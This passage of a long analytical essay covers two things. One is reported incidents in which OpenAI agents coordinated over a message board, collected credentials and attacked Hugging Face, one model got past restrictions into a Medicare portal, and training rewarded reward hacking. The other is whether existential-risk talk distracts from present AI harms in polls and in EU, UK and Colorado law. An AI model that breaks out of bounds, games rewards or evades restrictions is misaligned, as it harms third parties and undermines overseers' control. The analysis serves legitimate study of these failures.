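The agents easily pass the persistence test. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task, and that an agent with a harder task and more time to reason could be more likely to join the message board and the attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When one approach failed, the agents tried others, divided the work and passed on their notes before their runs ended.

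The goal behind the agents' persistence is less clear. Wanting to pass explains much of what they did, but some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit of helping spread to settings where nobody had asked for it.

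The agents' behavior is mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. Their interest in credentials and shared infrastructure looks like the pursuit of resources useful for almost any task. Self-preservation is harder to find, since agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. A group's goal might still make each agent expendable, but Bostrom's argument is usually about a single agent that protects itself.

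How stable the agents appear depends on which settings one compares. Although they had different tasks and ran on two different models, most of those that spent time on the message board behaved alike. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. But these agents were not typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, because most of those that found the board had already failed at an impossible task and started looking for a way round it.

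After the incident, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym again, this time using the instructions and software from its commercial products. These instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If that result holds up, a fairly ordinary change of setting removed nearly all of the behaviour in those cases, which makes it harder to say that the models had a fixed goal of breaking in wherever they could.

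OpenAI ran that test on its own models and has good reason to want a reassuring answer. Even if the result is accurate, a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents that can share what they find. On 10 July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others. The original instructions had also ruled out other routes to the flag, and the agents worked hard to get around that rule. Instructions can therefore change what such a system does, but it would be rash to assume that any particular instruction will.

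The evidence about causes comes mainly from training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by feeding inputs to a hidden original and studying the outputs. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to do so. It took control of the machine and changed the time from there, and training rewarded this too. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of this kind of probing rose as training continued.

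That closely fits Russell's account of a misspecified objective, since the engineers rewarded whatever looked like a solved problem. Thorstad had objected that known examples of agents learning the wrong behaviour involved very simple systems. These agents are not very simple, though what they did still fell far short of the catastrophe his argument was about.

Correlation during training doesn't prove a cause, and neither does the agents' written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. An agent that writes "I need the scorer's code" may well be reporting what drives it, but to be confident, researchers would have to alter the suspected cause and see the behaviour change.

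### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI model entered an Australian government website and gained access to unpublished statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learned of this in August while reviewing past incidents. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident, in an email to a publicly listed address.

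In late September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The breaches extended beyond Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

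On 6 October a parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but conceded it should have told the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company said it would welcome a law requiring firms to report such incidents.

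So someone answered for what the model had done, and sooner than anyone answered to the Dutch parents. But the Australian government could question Kwon only because his company had chosen to write to it. Nobody in Sydney would have gained anything by questioning the model, so the case supports the critics on accountability.

Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". OpenAI does not seem to have intended it, but "accidental" is a poor description of the model's behaviour, because the model went looking for answers and got past a restriction to find them in a government database. The lack of sophistication is not reassuring, because it suggests that a system needn't be very capable to cause this sort of trouble.

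### Negligence and unintended goals

Someone who thinks people are the real danger can recount the events of July without mentioning machine goals. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages in the shared service since May, and an internal team had noticed some of this by the end of that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The people on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

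Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company had also set its agents impossible tasks, allowed some of them to run for days, and removed safeguards that would probably have blocked many of their actions. On this reading, the remedy is competent management. The episode also counts against Pinker's hope that engineers will test their machines and correct the faults they find, since the engineers continued these tests after faults appeared.

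Someone who fears future systems will point out that no person chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to work together, and that nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. The agents found the target, recognised that it was out of bounds and attacked it because that seemed useful. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can only do what somebody tells them to do, even if Searle is right that nothing in the agents wanted anything.

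These two accounts are compatible because they mostly explain different things. Negligence explains why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they tried to reach another company's servers. A system that stopped when faced with an impossible task would have done no harm in the same badly run test. In Bryson's comparison with dogs, the owner is at fault for leaving the gate open, but the dog has still bitten someone. A court could hold OpenAI responsible on either account.

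They do differ over what will happen after OpenAI repairs its tests. If broken tasks and missing safeguards were the whole cause, agents with solvable tasks and clear instructions should stay within bounds. If training has given them a more general tendency to take whatever route earns a reward, they should also leave the permitted route when it works but is slower. Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks they can certainly solve, along with a forbidden shortcut that saves a lot of effort, and comparing how often they take it under several versions of the same instruction. The agent that copied the hidden software is a small piece of evidence for the general tendency, because OpenAI had given it a legitimate way to work.

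A better experiment would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one never receives a reward for going out of bounds. If both copies later attacked systems equally often, those rewards weren't the cause. If only the rewarded copy did, engineers would know where the behaviour came from and have some reason to think they could remove it. To test for a broader goal, such as gaining access for its own sake, researchers could tell agents that their score was final and see whether they kept collecting credentials. The July records contain hardly any evidence on this, because most of the leading agents stopped abruptly when their runs ended on 12 July.

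According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish after every serious incident whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. Both questions lay outside the scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed for the July attack. OpenAI has since shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. That is a sensible precaution with a system that broke into the infrastructure of two companies, including OpenAI itself, but it also means that nobody can rerun the model to see what it would do.

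## Whether fear of superintelligence lowers public concern about present harms

The break-in at Hugging Face gave newspapers a new reason to write about machines out of control. Critics have long worried that such stories make people forget about biased software and deepfakes. In 2024 Melanie Mitchell told El País that stressing existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues, who quote her, turn the complaint into a formal argument:

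1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

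They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear, and that extra money could pay for work on either kind of danger. They also doubt that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made the critics' own argument that current problems deserve our full attention.

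Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction may occur. They rely largely on a lack of evidence that talk of extinction causes the four effects, which is weaker support than evidence that it doesn't cause them. All four effects concern companies and politicians, so the argument leaves out ordinary readers. Yet readers are the easiest to test, because a researcher can show them frightening headlines and ask what worries them.

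### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

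They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

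Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the average change, in points on the scale, among people who read the existential headlines.

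| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
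| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four to pass that threshold by luck. The adjusted values correct for this.

The existential headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven changes in those ratings were increases, though only the increase in Study 1 was clear after adjustment.

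Hoes and Gilardi also stress that people were more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This doesn't test the distraction hypothesis, because concern about immediate harms could fall and still exceed concern about existential ones. Participants in Study 3 also rated the impact of existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which is hard to accept as a literal comparison between human extinction and a harm such as misinformation.

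### The result that did not repeat

One result in the table does fit the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. A plausible reason is that a biased hiring tool looks trivial to someone who has just read about human extinction. The P value rounds to zero before adjustment and is 0.051 after it. Missing the conventional 0.05 threshold by 0.001 is a poor reason to dismiss the result.

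A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise of 0.11 points. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Among the people in Study 3, that rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated all the statements.

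The article's title therefore claims a little more than its results support, and so does its discussion, which states without qualification that reading about existential risks does not reduce concern about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful when they summarize their results, saying that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, is less careful and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post argues that one worry about AI tends to go with another. The increase in Study 1 fits that idea, but the smaller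 and less certain increase in Study 3 is a reason not to rely on it.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader may see such stories every week for months. ChatGPT gave the headlines a uniform style, which made the comparison fair but may have removed what makes a real story memorable. People who sign up for paid surveys may differ from everyone else.

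Stated concern is also a poor guide to political action. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI and, in Study 2, whether they supported policies on AI. They also asked participants to rank the risks, but the main article gives no results for any of these three measures. The ranking results would be especially useful, because participants who rank extinction first must rank other risks lower, whereas they can rate themselves very concerned about every risk.

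A longer exposure would make a stronger test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Researchers asked how likely an existential catastrophe was, how confident people were in their answers, and how high a priority preventing it should be. The same design could test for distraction if the researchers added questions about discrimination and deepfakes, although people who go to a talk about extinction are not typical of the public.

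### Searches and followers in 2023

Before these experiments, the main evidence about public attention came from a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues use to support their verdict. Grunewald found that after the pause letter and the extinction statement made existential risk a popular subject, Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were generally about as common as before, or more so. Several researchers, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster.

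Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. For each standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright seemed to fall by the same amount. The estimates assume that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search. That assumption is unlikely to hold, since a single televised hearing could prompt both. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, calls this evidence weak.

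This evidence has another weakness as a test of the critics' claim. In the spring of 2023, journalists writing about extinction needed someone who disagreed, and Bender was an obvious choice, so her new followers may have come for the argument about superintelligence. Attention to Bender isn't the same as attention to the people she wants to protect, such as Robert Williams, who gains nothing when more people learn that she thinks extinction is a fantasy.

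### What Americans said after the warnings of 2026

Two polls from 2026 show how Americans answered before and after weeks of real warnings. In March, 55 per cent told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Then came the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 53 per cent still expected more harm than good in daily life, almost the same as in March.

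If fear of extinction displaced everyday worries, the second figure should probably have fallen further. But everyday worries also had other causes, which could have hidden a distracting effect. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in the year before March. In August, before Coxon resigned, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described growing concern among young people, who feared for their jobs. Without the extinction warnings, everyday worry might have kept rising.

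Comparing groups of people gives another clue. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. For three other risks the article gives figures by party:

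| Per cent who see a high risk of | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Democrats worried most about all three and Republicans least. This is evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, since one would then expect the group most afraid of extinction to be less afraid of something else. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that the gap is new. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. None of this shows that one worry causes another. Democrats may distrust a lightly regulated industry, or President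 Trump's handling of it, and so worry more about every harm.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the answers offered. In a Politico poll from mid-September, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Together these make a majority of 63 per cent, but without the moderate answers the total is 37 per cent, close to ABC's 33. The poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across all six countries, 55 to 65 per cent of people chose one of those three answers, according to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

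*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys to see how much the wording mattered. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent took it, and only 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. But in every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The general unease is therefore a more reliable finding than any single figure about extinction.

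Quinnipiac's September poll also gives some evidence against the worry that talk of autonomous machines hides the people behind them. Fifty-two per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Seventy-four per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Contrarian's essayist suspects that OpenAI hoped to shift the blame by talking of a mysterious creature, but most Americans were not persuaded.

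All these polls leave out harms that matter to the critics. People said a good deal about jobs, hacking and inequality, but none of the five risks in the ABC report is discrimination, wrongful arrest or sexual deepfakes. Someone can worry about losing her job to AI without having heard of the Dutch parents. YouGov's earlier *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* came somewhat closer to covering these harms. It found that 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 76 per cent about government surveillance, while 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That survey came before the autumn warnings, so repeating its questions would be a useful test of whether the warnings lowered concern about present harms.

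### Where attention has a limit

Survey respondents can say they worry about many things, but naming their top issues makes them choose. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues, and that 6 per cent includes people whose concern is jobs or deepfakes. For most voters, then, the two kinds of AI danger were hardly competing with each other, because other issues ranked above both.

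In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between such stories and their own lives. If they are right, fear of extinction produced too little action to have taken much energy away from campaigns against present harms. That may have changed in 2026, when protesters marched through London over the risk of extinction.

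Editors and legislators have to choose which issues to take up. Suppose a newspaper's only technology reporter writes eight long articles a month. In August, three are about software that screens tenants and job applicants. In September, she writes six about Coxon and rogue agents, which leaves time for only one about screening. Her readers might tell Hoes and Gilardi in October that they care about discrimination as much as before, but they would still know less about it. A rejected tenant who might have recognised her own case in the missing articles would see no reason to complain. The headline experiments couldn't detect this effect, because showing people a headline about extinction didn't displace any other coverage.

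Extinction coverage could also increase reporting on present harms. The editor might decide that AI has become important enough for a second reporter, and the newspaper might then publish more about tenants than before. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about present harms before and after a burst of extinction coverage, and compare them with stories on an unrelated subject. Studies of what newspapers emphasise can't settle this by themselves. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines, by Roe and Perkins, as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, but the study doesn't show which stories editors would otherwise have run.

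*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities. The first took place in spring 2022 and the second from 9 May to 20 June 2023, when the statement warning of extinction from AI was in the news. Support for regulating AI rose between the surveys, especially among Republicans. Most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, so they were still aware of nearer dangers. But they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may depend heavily on whichever experts reach them first.

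Freire and colleagues make the same distinction between people and institutions. They think the headline experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, in which one fear replaces another in a person's mind. The experiments don't settle who sets agendas, whose expertise counts or what regulators attend to. Freire and colleagues also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see. For example, if a committee spends nine of its ten days of hearings on superintelligence, it has only one day left to hear from Robert Williams, even if its members care deeply about wrongful arrests.

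## Whether laws, regulators and research have shifted away from present harms

Since 2023 several governments have weakened or postponed rules against discrimination by algorithms while gaining new powers over the most advanced AI models. The distraction hypothesis predicts exactly this, but other causes could produce the same result. A case is good evidence of displacement only if it meets three conditions:

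- Effect: work on present harms fell or stalled.
- Timing: this happened after concern about superintelligence had grown.
- Cause: a record, such as a speech, a legal text or a court filing, shows that this concern contributed to the change.

Suppose an equality regulator moves five of its ten technical experts from hiring tools to tests of advanced models, and the minutes show that the minister feared a machine takeover. That case meets all three conditions. If the minutes show only that employers had complained about the cost of audits, the case does not meet the condition on cause, even if the dates match.

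It is hard to prove that fears of superintelligent machines drew officials' attention away from present harms, because officials don't always write down their real reasons, and a topic can drop off an agenda without anyone deciding to remove it. Without a record of that cause, the claim is unproven but not refuted. The case against it is stronger where the record supports another cause.

### Britain after Bletchley

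In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also held talks on AI, called the Hiroshima process. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that both put speculative catastrophes ahead of harms that researchers had already documented, and calls the result a "visibility gap".

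A review of 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models identified 14 categories of harm, grouped by whether they affect individuals, societies or the natural world. A substantial group of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. According to the review, people also mean different things by "risk". If a company discovers that its screening software makes racially biased recommendations, policymakers may worry about the applicants' rights while the company worries about its reputation.

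The review shows that by the time of the summit, ministers had plenty of research on present harms to discuss. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues didn't count how the delegates spent their time, and they don't identify any law, inspection or budget for addressing present harms that was lost because of the summit. The newest papers they reviewed date from October 2023, so the review can't show what happened to research afterwards. It supports the complaint about the summit's agenda better than the claim that work on present harms was displaced.

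The summit's results were broader than its agenda. The foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls that report "a key outcome" of Bletchley. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has sections on bias, fake content, privacy and copyright as well as one on loss of control. Roytburg and Miller (2025) are therefore too harsh when they complain, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, that it largely neglected bias and fairness. The report's reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, where most of Domínguez Hernández's co-authors worked. The senior advisers to a later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), include Arvind Narayanan alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

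Critics have a better example in the AI Safety Institute. When the British government launched it at the summit, it said the institute would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

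An official body thus stated in writing that it was dropping bias, a present harm, because other risks were more serious, which is the reasoning the critics fear. But the institute's new list doesn't clearly point to superintelligence, and it includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. The announcement came three days after an international AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned against excessive regulation. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. Kyle's department presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth. A wish to please Washington and investors would explain the new name and the decision to drop bias at least as well as fear of a runaway machine.

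It is also unclear how much work the country lost, because a promise to explore bias does not mean that a team was studying it. A proper test would compare what the institute published on bias before and after the change. The institute is also only one of several public bodies. Ofcom, which has separate legal powers, opened its investigation into X and the Grok images eleven months after the change.

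### The European Union's postponed rules

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for recruitment, credit, education, policing, migration and the courts. Systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits are also high-risk, so these duties would probably apply to a model like the one the Dutch tax authorities used.

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

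For some people the delay will last much longer than 16 months. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to new employers for years without meeting the duties. An applicant screened by that tool in 2030 may have less protection than one screened by a newer tool.

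This clearly set back protection against present harms. The legislators explain in the preamble that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that should supervise and certify high-risk systems, and that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament gave much the same explanation when it announced the deal negotiators reached in May, in a statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduces.

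Delays to the standards support this point. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so without standards it has to guess what will satisfy a regulator. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission asked in May 2023 for two standards organisations to write them. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

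The standards writers had not been busy with superintelligence either. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked them for any standards on general-purpose models, the large models behind systems like ChatGPT.

The timing looks more suspicious, because the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk duties should have begun. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according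 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

But legislators had set the starting date for these powers in 2024, and nobody brought it forward when the high-risk duties were delayed. The powers also serve people concerned about present harms. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, which partly answers DAIR's complaint about data theft. Brussels also assigned few staff to the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported days before the powers began that the unit evaluating models had 36 people.

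Missing standards delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, where the Commission pointed companies to a code of practice instead. It offered the makers of hiring tools no equivalent, and legislators gave them more time. This difference favoured the rules that people worried about advanced models care most about. A practical explanation is that a few large companies build the leading models and one office in Brussels supervises them, whereas banks, schools, employers and police forces in 27 countries use high-risk systems, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise their use were not ready.

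Companies had also asked for the delay. According to *Brussels blinks on AI*, by the compliance training firm VinciWorks, industry groups argued that the original dates would create legal uncertainty and make manufacturers prove the same things twice. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) notes that people defended the Omnibus with phrases such as "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She is no ally of the AI ethics community, since she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and complains that the Omnibus only postponed them. But she describes the politics in terms of business costs, not extinction.

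The same law also created a new protection against a present harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by an Irish law firm, explains how the ban applies to the companies that supply such systems. A system comes under it in either of two situations:

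- The system's purpose is to make such images, as with an "undressing" app.
- The system has other purposes, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this.

The second situation matters for general image generators and chatbots, because their providers can't escape the ban just by forbidding such images in their terms of use. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage that applies to general-purpose models. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

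The Omnibus even makes it easier to check AI systems for bias. Checking whether a scoring tool treats ethnic groups differently requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally forbids companies to process. The AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it, with safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other systems. However, the AI Act will not require most of them to check for bias until December 2027.

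### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. The law, which never took effect, focused on discrimination. It would have required companies that built or used high-risk systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and run a programme to manage the risks.

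Very soon after Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, he and AI companies complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his order singled out Colorado's, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*.

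Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) describes how quickly the law then collapsed:

1. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state. It argued that the law would force it to redesign the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's view of fairness, and so violate its freedom of speech.
2. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that companies can prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
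3. On 27 April, with the agreement of the state's own attorney general, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement.
4. On 1 May legislators introduced a replacement bill. Both chambers passed it within eight days, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the detailed rules in time. xAI's lawsuit was still going on in October, when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described preparations for a hearing on those rules.

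The new law keeps more protections than its critics sometimes suggest. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), a company must tell people before it uses software that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must give them more information within 30 days. In some circumstances, they can correct their data and ask for a human to review the decision. In Colorado, a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley would at least know that software had been involved.

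But the company no longer has to check whether its software discriminates, and an applicant who knows only about her own rejection can't check for herself. She can't sue under the new law either, because only the attorney general can enforce it, and in some cases a company gets 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act.

The case easily meets the condition about effect but clearly fails the one about cause. Attorney General Pam Bondi accused states such as Colorado of coercing companies into making harmful products that advance "a radical, far left worldview". The government and xAI argued about what fairness is and whether a state may demand it, while the companies that lobbied the legislature argued about cost. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, so he may well think bias trivial compared with extinction, but his company's reported claims don't rely on that view.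 The timing doesn't support the distraction hypothesis either, because Polis signed the repeal two months before the break-in at Hugging Face and four months before Coxon resigned.

### What other states did

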